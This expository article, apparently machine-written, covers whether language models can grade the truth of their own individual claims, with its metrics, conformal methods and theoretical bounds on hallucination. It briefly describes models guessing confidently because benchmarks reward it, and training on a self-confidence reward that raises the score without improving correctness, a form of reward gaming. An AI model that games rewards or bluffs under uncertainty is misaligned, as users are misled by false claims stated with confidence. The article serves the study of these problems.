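# Can language models grade their own claims? Evidence on claim-level calibration

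## What it means for a model to grade its own claims

Claim-level calibration is how closely a language model's confidence in the individual statements it makes matches how often such statements are true. Longer answers often mix true statements with false ones, and checking each one against an outside source takes time and money. Self-grading uses the model's own confidence instead. Whether this works depends on how accurate that confidence is and what it is used for.

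A four-sentence biography of Mary I of England shows the problem. A model wrote it on request, and Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) print it in *FActScore*, which presents a method for measuring the factual accuracy of generated text. According to the biography, Mary was queen of England and Ireland from July 1553 until her death, and her parents were Henry VIII and his first wife, Catherine of Aragon. It adds that after Henry annulled the marriage, her status became uncertain and she lost her place in the succession, and that when her half-brother Edward VI succeeded their father in 1547, Mary had to live with being officially declared illegitimate.

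An atomic claim is a single statement of fact, taken from a longer text, that a reader can check by itself. One reasonable way of splitting the biography gives twelve:

1. Mary was queen of England.
2. She was queen of Ireland.
3. Her reign began in July 1553.
4. It lasted until her death.
5. Henry VIII was her father.
6. Catherine of Aragon was her mother.
7. Catherine was Henry's first wife.
8. Henry annulled the marriage.
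9. Mary then lost her place in the succession.
10. Edward VI was her half-brother.
11. Edward succeeded Henry in 1547.
12. An official declaration made Mary illegitimate.

All twelve claims are true. If the model had written July 1554 instead, eleven of the twelve would still be true, and a confidence of 0.92 for the whole text would be a good estimate of that share. But an editor couldn't use that number to find the mistake, because it applies equally to the wrong date and to the correct claim about Catherine of Aragon. The number is even less useful if it is read as the chance that every claim is true. If each of the twelve claims independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95 to the twelfth power, or 0.54, even though each claim is fairly safe.

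Real errors are often this small. Min and colleagues found one generated text that said the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2023, where Wikipedia has November 2020, and another that changed a baseball player's Pitcher of the Week award to Pitcher of the Year. Sentences are also too coarse a unit. In biographies written by the ChatGPT of early 2023, the average sentence contained 4.4 facts, and 40% of sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) points out that the correct text around an error also hides it from readers.

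### Where correctness labels come from

A correctness label marks a claim as true or false. It comes from outside the model, from a person, a reference text or a program. Min and colleagues first made their labels by hand, using biographies of 183 people generated by three commercial systems. Annotators corrected a machine's split of the biographies into atomic facts. Other annotators then compared each fact with English Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The annotation cost $4 per biography. Two annotators labelled each fact in a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 88 to 96% of those facts, depending on the system.

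Because of that price, a language model usually does the labelling. In the automated FActScore, a program retrieves Wikipedia passages about the person and places them in a prompt with the atomic fact and the question "True or False?". An evaluating model then answers. The passages make this an outside verdict. When ChatGPT answered the same question without them, about biographies it had written itself, it accepted 90% of the facts, while human annotators had accepted 58%. With the passages, ChatGPT accepted 65%.

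*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extended the procedure beyond biographies. A model goes through the response sentence by sentence and extracts only claims about checkable events or states, leaving out opinion, advice and fiction. The procedure then searches Google for each claim, and a model compares the claim with up to ten results. (*Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses GPT-5 as the model.) A claim counts as "supported" only if the results support every part of it. All other claims count as "unsupported", a much broader category than "false". In a human check of 320 claims, the search results contradicted only 2.8% and were inconclusive for about 42%.

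So the labels contain errors, more often when VeriScore rejects a claim than when it accepts one. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, had two people label 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84% of claims, a respectable rate given that the annotators matched each other on only 78%. Where both annotators agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted and 65% of those it rejected. The choice of evidence matters even more, since measured accuracy fell by about twenty percentage points when they checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search.

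Careful human labelling does better. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators recorded the passage behind each verdict. Two more people then used those passages to relabel 50 claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. Even established benchmarks contain some noise. According to *DeepFact* (2026), as automatic checkers improve, their remaining disagreements with benchmark labels come mostly from bad labels and ambiguous claims.

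Label noise distorts any measurement of a model's confidence. If a model assigns 0.95 confidence to a set of claims and 95% of them are true, it is perfectly calibrated on that set. But if 6% of the labels flip at random, only 89.6% of the claims will be labeled true, and the model will appear overconfident by about five points. An error rate of 6% is realistic. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) reports a check of 30 samples that found a 6.4% error rate in its GPT-4o labels, including errors in splitting responses into claims.

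### Four ways to read confidence

A model has no single dial marked "confidence". Researchers compute a number from its behaviour, and they do so in four main ways.

Token probability uses what the model computes anyway. At every step it gives each possible next token a probability, and for a claim written as tokens $t_1,\dots,t_m$ after a context $x$ these multiply, so their logarithms add:

$$\log P(t_1,\dots,t_m \mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p(t_i \mid t_{<i},x)$$

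Long claims get low products simply for being long. A common remedy, used for example in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), is the geometric mean:

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p(t_i \mid t_{<i},x)\right)$$

If a claim has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and their geometric mean is 0.71, but neither figure is the probability that the claim is true. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) stress in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that the model's probability spreads over different wordings of one answer, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" take probability from each other. In a biography it also spreads over topics, so a sentence about schooling may be improbable only because one about family was just as likely to come next. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large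 Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* proposes a correction called Claim Conditioned Probability. For each word of the claim, a separate program sorts the model's alternatives into those that keep the meaning and those that contradict it. The word's score depends only on how probability divides between these two groups, and the claim's score is the product of its words' scores.

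P(True) puts the finished claim back to the model as a question. The method comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. In the version that *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* applies to single claims, the prompt contains one claim, tells the model to rely on its internal knowledge, and permits only "True" or "False" as a reply. The confidence is

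$$P(\text{True})=p(\text{"True"} \mid \text{prompt containing the claim})$$

This is still a token probability, but the wording of the reply is fixed, so the probability is no longer split among paraphrases. Computing it requires access to the model's output probabilities, which companies do not always provide. A variant adds the topic of the text to the prompt to give the model context for the claim.

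Stated confidence needs nothing but the model's text. The prompt asks for a rating from 0 to 10 of how sure the model is that the claim is true, and the researcher divides by ten. Papers call this verbalized confidence. Such a scale has only eleven steps, and a finer reading is possible where output probabilities are available. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that looks at the digit following "0." in the model's statement and averages over all ten digits $d$:

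$$c=\sum_{d=0}^{9}P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10}+0.05\right)$$

A model that puts probability 0.7 on 9 and 0.3 on 6 as the first decimal digit gets a confidence of 0.86, although on most runs it would print a number starting with 0.9.

The consistency score ignores the model's opinion of the claim and looks at whether the claim comes up again. The researcher samples further responses to the original prompt, twenty in *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, and has a language model judge whether each one supports the claim:

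$$\text{consistency}=\frac{\text{number of sampled responses that support the claim}}{\text{number of sampled responses}}$$

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, use a version that averages the probability of support over the samples instead of counting yes and no. The score depends on how one treats samples that don't mention the claim. If eight of twenty biographies support a claim, two contradict it and ten don't mention it, the score is 0.4 when all twenty are counted and 0.8 when those ten are left out. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem by turning each claim into questions and sampling new answers to them. They also note that no method of this kind can distinguish knowledge from a mistake that the model learned from its training data and repeats in every sample.

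A model's training affects all four readings. After pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict existing text, most developers add preference tuning, which trains it towards the preferred of two or more responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices and turns its predictions into a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to increase that reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no reward model. It trains on fixed pairs of a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, with a frozen copy of the model as the baseline. Neither procedure requires claims given a probability of 0.8 to be right 80% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes evidence that after RLHF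 a stated number can be better calibrated than the raw token probabilities. However, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites studies that disagree about which reading is best, and shows that the way of measuring can change which one ranks first, even for identical answers.

### Calibration and discrimination

Give each claim $i$ a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1 and a label $y_i$, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. A model is calibrated if confidence matches frequency at every level, so that of the claims held at 0.8, 80% are true:

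$$P(y=1 \mid c=\beta)=\beta \quad \text{for every } \beta \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. One sorts $N$ claims into $K$ bins by confidence and takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of true claims, weighted by the number of claims $n_k$ in the bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\left|\text{share true}_k-\text{average confidence}_k\right|$$

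Zero is perfect. Discrimination is a separate property: how well confidence separates true claims from false ones, whatever scale it uses. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen true claim $i$ has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false claim $j$, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(c_i>c_j \mid y_i=1,\,y_j=0)+\tfrac{1}{2}P(c_i=c_j \mid y_i=1,\,y_j=0)$$

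Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and label, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

A set of ten claims, eight true and two false, is enough to show how the measures differ. Model A gives all ten a confidence of 0.8, while model B gives 0.6 to each true claim and 0.5 to each false one.

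| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.42 | 0.178 | 1 |

Model A shows that a model can be well calibrated and still grade its claims poorly. It has a better ECE and Brier score than Model B, but it gives every claim the same confidence, so its scores can't be used to identify either false claim. Model B is badly calibrated, but its scores distinguish both false claims from the true ones. Post-hoc calibration, which rescales confidence with a function fitted on labelled examples, could correct B's scores by stretching their scale, but it can't improve A's grading because A's rescaled scores would still all be the same.

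### Four uses, four demands

Which of the two models is better depends on the job. The simplest job is dropping doubtful claims, where a program deletes every claim with confidence below a threshold. Bouchard and colleagues call this uncertainty-aware decoding and found it highly effective at making long answers more factual. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* tests a related procedure, in which a program splits five sampled responses into claims, keeps those with high confidence, and has a language model combine them into one answer. The share of true claims rose from 0.502 to 0.575 for Qwen2-7B, a small open model, and from 0.475 to 0.501 for Llama3-8B. Dropping claims requires discrimination near the threshold but hardly any calibration, since the threshold can be adjusted to suit the scale of the confidence scores.

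Accuracy alone doesn't measure how much information is lost when claims are cut. A biography cut down to its one safest claim can be 100% accurate. VeriScore therefore combines precision, the share of claims that are supported, with a form of recall. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by $K$, a typical number of claims for that kind of text, capped at 1.

The priorities reverse when the scores are meant to warn a reader. Someone who sees "80%" beside a drug dose or a court date will act on the figure, so about 80% of the claims marked that way have to be true. Model B would mislead that reader on every line, with 0.6 beside statements that are always true and 0.5 beside statements that never are. Model A would at least give an accurate general warning, though without showing which claims to check.

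A self-grade can also rank training examples. FLAME, one of the five training methods that Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce, ranks a model's responses to a factual instruction by their share of supported claims and uses the ranking for DPO training. The model's average confidence in its claims could replace that share. Only the order of responses to the same prompt would then matter, so uniform overconfidence would do no harm. However, training would reinforce errors that the model repeats with high confidence, because responses containing them would rank higher.

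The most demanding use makes confidence the sole training reward. This is a form of label-free training, in which the reward or preference comes from the model's own confidence or self-agreement, without correctness labels. In the other three uses, the score describes output that already exists. Here, training changes the model to raise the score, so it can reward changes that raise the score without making the model right more often. Rewards tied to outside answers already have this weakness. Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with FAITH, whose practice examples are short answers and whose reward accepts any prediction contained in the reference answer. When asked for full-length responses, the retrained model gave replies of about one word. A confidence reward isn't checked against outside answers at all. The model can earn it through sharpening, which means making its most likely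 answers even more likely, whether they are right or wrong.

### The study that made self-grading look promising

The idea that a model might grade its own claims owes much to a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They tested four language models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, nearly always straight from pretraining. They first gave the models multiple-choice questions from large public test collections and recorded the probability each model assigned to each option. When the prompt listed the options and labelled them (A), (B), (C), the largest models were well calibrated, even on deliberately tricky questions. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

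Calibration depended heavily on the question format. It got worse when the model had to write out its chosen option instead of giving the letter. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Twenty solved examples did not fix the problem. Asking whether a proposed answer was true or false worked much better. In that format, the largest model was well calibrated except at the extremes, where it was overconfident.

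Kadavath and colleagues had each model answer trivia, arithmetic, sentence-completion, school mathematics and programming questions. They then showed it one of its own answers and measured P(True), the probability it assigned to that answer being true. Without examples in the prompt, the method did poorly, and values clustered around 0.5. With twenty examples, P(True) was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 0.5 were correct far more often than answers in general. This gap grew with model size, which the researchers took as a sign that checking improves faster than answering. Showing the model five of its sampled answers before asking about one of them helped further on short questions, but less on code and mathematics.

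Two of their findings qualify the positive results. Answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge, so a model's own answers are relatively hard for it to judge. The prompts that worked best also contained examples already marked true or false. Farquhar and colleagues therefore classify P(True) in this form as a supervised method, because it uses correctness labels, though only a few.

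Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". For training data, they sampled thirty answers per trivia question and checked each against the reference answer. The largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. On tasks not used in this training, its AUROC ranged from 0.606 for sentence completion to 0.928 for arithmetic, and calibration was often poor. They also briefly tested a model after RLHF. Its calibration at first looked very bad, but raising the temperature to 2.5 fixed most of the problem. Temperature divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities, so raising it flattens the distribution. They warned that heavier tuning might harm calibration in ways that such an adjustment could not fix.

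The study's longest outputs were Python functions and worked solutions to school mathematics problems, and each was graded as a whole. The other outputs were each a word, a name or a number. The researchers wrote that they ultimately wanted calibrated confidence in long-form answers, but no task asked for a paragraph containing a dozen facts that could each be wrong independently. For texts of that kind, *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* later reported an expected calibration error (ECE) of around 0.10, even with its most robust measure of confidence.

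## What theory says about replacing labels with confidence

Even an ECE of zero wouldn't make confidence a good substitute for correctness labels. Suppose two graders rate the same 100 claims, 80 of which are true. Grader A gives every claim a confidence of 0.8, as Model A did in the earlier example. Grader B gives 0.95 to 60 claims, of which 57 are true, and 0.575 to the other 40, of which 23 are true. Both graders are perfectly calibrated, since 80/100 is 0.8, 57/60 is 0.95 and 23/40 is 0.575.

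Only B's scores distinguish between claims. There are 80 × 20 = 1,600 ways to pair a true claim with a false one. B gives the true claim the higher score in 57 × 17 = 969 pairs and gives both claims the same score in 562. Ties count as half, so B's AUROC is (969 + 281)/1,600, or about 0.78. A ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5. The Brier scores are 0.16 for A and about 0.126 for B.

Suppose a program turns B's scores into labels. If it accepts the top group as true, it makes 3 mistakes in 60, which is about as good as the machine-made labels researchers already use. If it also calls the other 40 claims false, it is wrong about 23 of them. That makes 26 wrong labels in all, compared with 20 if it had called all 100 claims true. B is useful only if the program can leave the bottom group unlabelled or send those 40 claims to a person. Training on the accepted claims would still teach the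 model three false ones. Theoretical work on sharpening examines what such training can achieve.

Real models can behave like Grader A. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several confidence methods on questions from the TriviaQA dataset. One of them, Platt scaling, adjusts a model's confidence scores afterwards by fitting an S-shaped curve to labelled examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, it had the lowest ECE of any method tested, 0.013, but its AUROC was 0.495, no better than guessing. The method with the best AUROC, 0.638, had an ECE of 0.242.

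### What the Brier score adds up

The Brier score does separate A from B, and a short derivation shows where the difference comes from. Put all claims with the same confidence into one group. Group $k$ has $n_k$ claims with confidence $c_k$, and a share $o_k$ of them is true. Over all $N$ claims the share is $o$. For a claim $i$ in group $k$ with label $y_i$, write the error as

$$c_k-y_i=(c_k-o_k)+(o_k-y_i)$$

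and square it. The cross term averages to zero within the group, because the labels there average $o_k$. The last part, squared, averages to the variance of a yes-or-no label, $o_k(1-o_k)$. The mean squared error in group $k$ is therefore

$$(c_k-o_k)^2+o_k(1-o_k)$$

The variance of all the labels together, $o(1-o)$, equals the average variance within groups plus the variance between them:

$$o(1-o)=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}\,o_k(1-o_k)+\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-o)^2$$

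Solving this for the within-group part and substituting it gives

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(c_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{o(1-o)}_{\text{base rate}}$$

| | Calibration | Resolution | Base rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Grader B | 0 | 0.034 | 0.16 | 0.126 |

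Both graders have a calibration term of zero and a base-rate term of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which depends only on the claims. They differ only in resolution. A puts every claim in one group, whose share of true claims is the overall share, so its resolution is zero. B's groups lie 0.15 above and 0.225 below the overall share, so its resolution is 0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.225² = 0.034. A grader that always gave 1 to true claims and 0 to false ones would have a resolution of 0.16 and a Brier score of zero. By this measure, B has about a fifth of the information in correctness labels.

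Rescaling can shrink the calibration term, but it can't create resolution, which has to come from something the model knows about the individual claim. (A grader gets its best expected Brier score by reporting its true probabilities, which is why some researchers use the score as a training reward.)

The base-rate term also makes Brier scores from different tests hard to compare. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, Abbasli and colleagues report a near-perfect Brier score of 0.007 for Mistral-7B after rescaling, but an AUROC of only 0.554. A different method on the same test got a Brier score of 0.997, close to the worst possible. Both Brier scores make sense if nearly every answer had the same label, in which case giving every answer the same confidence could also produce a near-perfect score.

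### Errors that cancel across topics

Confidence scores can be calibrated on average but too high on some topics and too low on others. Suppose a model gives many claims a confidence of 0.9, and 98% of those about capital cities are true but only 82% of those about birth dates. On an even mix of the two topics, 90% are true, so the score is calibrated. But a genealogist who asks only about birth dates will find 18 errors per hundred claims instead of the expected 10, while a geography teacher who asks only about capitals will find two.

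Differences between real question sets can be much larger. In tests by Abbasli and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning before answering, and its confidence was the length-adjusted probability of its tokens. The ECE was 0.027 on TriviaQA and 0.488 on TruthfulQA.

Multicalibration is a stronger requirement that addresses this problem. One first lists the groups of claims that matter, such as topics, languages or types of question. The confidence must then be calibrated inside every group $g$ on the list $G$:

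$$P(y=1\mid c=\beta,\ \text{claim in } g)=\beta\quad\text{for every }\beta\text{ and every } g \text{ in } G$$

Groups may overlap, so a claim about a drug dose can count under both medicine and numbers. In the example, the model would have to lower its 0.9 to 0.82 for birth dates and raise it to 0.98 for capitals. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) notes that no method can guarantee a calibrated probability for each individual input, so the groups can't be narrowed to single claims.

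Multicalibration takes more labels than ordinary calibration. With 20 topics and ten levels of confidence, there are 200 combinations to check, and 100 labelled claims in one combination are enough to estimate a true rate of 0.9 only to within about three percentage points. Multicalibration also doesn't guarantee that a grader can tell true claims from false ones within a topic. A grader that gives 0.98 to every claim about capitals and 0.82 to every claim about birth dates meets the requirement for those two topics, but within each topic it gives every claim the same number, as Grader A does. If the group were "English history", a multicalibrated grader could give all twelve claims in the biography of Mary I the same number.

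### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that turn a score into a decision rule with a guaranteed error rate, whether or not the score is calibrated. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, state the aim for text. The user picks an error rate $\alpha$, and a procedure $T$ edits each response $y$ so that

$$P(T(y)\text{ is factually correct})\ge 1-\alpha$$

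They credit Mohri and Hashimoto with a simple version of $T$ for long responses, which drops uncertain claims. The threshold can come from split conformal prediction, the standard form of the method:

1. Collect $n$ prompts of the kind the system will face, generate a response to each, and split the responses into claims.
2. Record the model's confidence in every claim, and label the claim true or false.
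3. For each response $i$, find $r_i$, the highest confidence of any false claim in it, or 0 if it has none. Deleting everything at or below $r_i$ would leave only true claims.
4. Sort the $n$ values and take the one at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold $q$.

With 99 labelled responses and $\alpha=0.1$, the threshold $q$ is the 90th smallest value of $r$. The program deletes every claim in a new response with confidence $q$ or lower. The edited text is free of errors if the new response's unknown $r$ is at most $q$. If the new prompt comes from the same distribution as the other 99, this $r$ is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is at most $q$ is at least 90%.

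This argument doesn't require a good score, but a bad one makes the result useless, because how much text survives depends on discrimination. If a grader gives every claim the same confidence and ten or more of the 99 responses contain an error, then $q$ equals that confidence and the program deletes everything. The guarantee still holds, because an empty answer contains no false claims.

The method also needs labels to find $r_i$ in step 3. Labelling a few hundred responses can replace labelling every future one, but their prompts must resemble the future prompts. If the labelled set is about film stars and the new prompts are about local councillors, the model may make confident mistakes more often about the councillors, and the ranking argument no longer applies. Mistakes in the labels also affect the guarantee. If the threshold is fitted to an automatic checker's verdicts, the guarantee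 covers how often that checker would approve the text, which may differ from how often the text is right.

Even when all the conditions hold, the 90% is an average over prompts, so it could combine 98% for film stars with 82% for councillors, just as in ordinary calibration. Jiang and colleagues mention a refinement by Cherian and colleagues that uses an adaptive form of conformal prediction. The 90% is also an average over the labelled sets one might have drawn, and an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low. Learn-Then-Test addresses this second problem. It uses the labelled data to test, for each candidate setting, the hypothesis that the error rate exceeds a limit $\epsilon$, and keeps only the settings for which it rejects that hypothesis. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every setting it keeps has an error rate of at most $\epsilon$.

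Jiang and colleagues use Learn-Then-Test to make claims vaguer instead of deleting them. Their system samples many answers to a question, groups those that mean the same, and builds larger and larger sets of answers around the most frequent one. A language model then writes a statement that covers each set. If the sampled answers for the largest US city were split between Los Angeles and New York, the system would answer "a coastal city". With this method, a seven-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o for factual accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, by being less specific. Its answers became more reliable, but a vaguer answer can leave out the detail the reader wanted, such as the city's name.

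### Why a calibrated base model produces false facts

The methods so far take the model's text as given. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower bound on how many hallucinations, or plausible but false statements, a model's text must contain. The bound is for base models, which have only been pretrained.

They consider arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a certain person ate for lunch last Tuesday. To make the result as strong as possible, they assume ideal conditions. The training documents are all true, each contains at most one such fact, and there is no prompt to mislead the model. The argument then has three steps:

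- Some facts are missing from the training data. A classical estimate due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good puts the chance that the next fact is a new one at roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If half the lunches in the data appear once, about half of all future lunch reports will be new.
- A calibrated model gives unseen statements about as much total probability as they have in real language, so about half of the lunches it generates will be ones it has never seen.
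- The training data contain nothing that separates the true unseen lunches from the false ones, and the false ones are vastly more numerous. Nearly all of that half will be false.

In symbols, with $n$ training documents and under a regularity condition on the facts, the following holds with probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{hallucination rate}\ \ge\ \text{share of facts seen once}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

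The last two terms are small for large training sets and for facts that have many false alternatives. Kalai and Vempala also construct a calibrated model whose hallucination rate is no higher than the share of facts seen once, so nobody can improve the bound much in general. The bound predicts little for facts that appear repeatedly in the data, and it doesn't cover systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523. References to books and articles usually appear many times, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and Vempala attribute such errors to other causes, perhaps limited model capacity.

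In this theorem, "calibration" refers to how often the model generates a statement compared with how often the statement occurs in real language, whereas calibration for claims concerns the model's confidence that a statement is true. A model could invent lunches at the rate the theorem requires and still give each of them a low P(True) when asked. Kalai and Vempala consider their result consistent with the evidence that models can recognize their own hallucinations. But the third step does limit self-grading. If the training data contain no clue to somebody's birthday, the best-calibrated confidence is 1/365 for every date. That score would correctly show that the model doesn't know the birthday, but it couldn't identify the right date.

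Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found in simulations that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen only once in training. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made calibration worse and, in some cases, halved the hallucination rate.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration does not by itself solve the problem. They drop calibration but keep the assumptions that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The risk of false statements then depends on how much probability the model puts on statements outside its training data. Any model that produces such statements will, with high probability, produce false ones. They also show that one version of the original bound becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough, and they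 prove a version without that weakness.

The main objection to both results concerns their assumptions. Das and Srivastava explain that a "fact" in this framework is any statement that the source of the training data could produce. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something true that Wikipedia lacks. The assumption that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true also excludes inference. A model that has read who Mary's and Edward's parents were can work out that he was her half-brother, even if no training document says so. Kalai and Vempala concede that their regularity conditions may fail for facts with some systematic component, and that the real world may allow lower hallucination rates than their idealized model does. The bound is most convincing for isolated details like birth dates.

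Others have separately argued from computability theory that no model can answer every possible question correctly. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) responds with a proof that enough good data and a suitable algorithm can make the probability of such errors arbitrarily small. This is compatible with the bound for arbitrary facts because that bound shrinks as fewer facts appear only once in the training data.

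### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers train base models further before releasing them, so the false claims that survive this training need another explanation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers one, and a revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The paper begins with a more general bound for base models, which ties generating text directly to grading it.

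Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test by calling a statement valid when its own probability for the statement exceeds $1/|E|$, where $E$ is the set of possible errors and $V$ the set of valid statements. The share of statements that it misclassifies limits how accurate its own writing can be:

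$$\text{error rate in generated text}\ \ge\ 2\times\text{misclassification rate}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration at that one threshold. Pretraining tends to make it small, because if $\delta$ were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions. If a model misclassifies 10% of the test, about 20% of what it generates will be wrong, minus the small corrections. So a base model whose token probabilities poorly separate valid statements from random errors must also write many falsehoods. The bound is less informative about good graders. In practice, a self-grade has to catch the model's own errors, which were plausible enough for the model to write and are much harder to spot than random ones.

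Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. For example, a program that answers from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates. They attribute hallucinations in later versions to how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors.

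Their remedy is to subtract $L$ points for a wrong answer and to state this rule in the question. A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects $p-L(1-p)$ points from answering and none from abstaining, so it should answer only if

$$p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer sets the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5, a penalty of 3 sets it at 0.75, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 0.9. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) applies a penalty of 4 (a threshold of 0.8) to systems that look up documents before answering, but doesn't tell them about it. This measures how readily the systems abstain by default. Stating the penalty would also test whether they can adjust to it.

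Kalai and colleagues tested stated scoring rules on SimpleQA with four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The instructions offered partial credit for abstaining, which is mathematically equivalent to a penalty for wrong answers. All four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero, which is worse than if it had refused every question. This means that fewer than 75% and 90% of their attempted answers were right, respectively.

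The experiment also tested a simple form of self-checking in which the model answered twice, compared the two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30.

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the whole explanation. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, must always produce a next token and has no internal representation of what it does and doesn't know. Changing the incentives would then change the model's style but not the cause of its false answers. As evidence, they cite experiments with an external checker that blocked every false answer. But "I don't know" is also a sequence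 of tokens, and nothing in the architecture prevents a model from producing it. It is also hard to reconcile a lack of any usable signal of ignorance with the results of Kadavath and colleagues, whose largest model could often predict which new trivia questions it would get right. The external checker's success shows that correctness labels work, which neither side disputes.

A more serious difficulty is that models may not act on the confidence they have. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews several experiments. In one, RiskEval, models abstained about equally often whatever penalty the prompt stated, but results improved when a program then applied the threshold to their stated confidence. In another, models were trained by reinforcement learning with the threshold in the prompt, but their decisions still did not depend on it. In a third, models responded much more to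 a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. This might explain why the four models in the *Nature* study did adjust, since its main runs used rewards. However, a small comparison by Kalai and colleagues suggested that penalties worked similarly. For self-grading, the experiments overall favor having a program apply the threshold.

It also remains unclear how much of the problem comes from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but don't separate them experimentally. Their theory also counts a whole response as an error if it contains any falsehood. Under that rule, a model that is 95% sure of each of twelve independent claims in a biography has a 54% chance of getting them all right, so with a penalty of 3 it should decline to write the biography. If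 the same penalty applied to each claim separately, it should state all twelve.

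## Measurements on text: confidence in single claims and sentences

Measurements on long answers show that a model's confidence in a single claim gives some but limited information about whether the claim is true. The best scores rank a random true claim above a random false one about 67 to 84% of the time, and few are well calibrated. The newest models in these studies came out in 2025, so the figures may not hold for models released in 2026.

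### Agreement between samples and the model's own opinion

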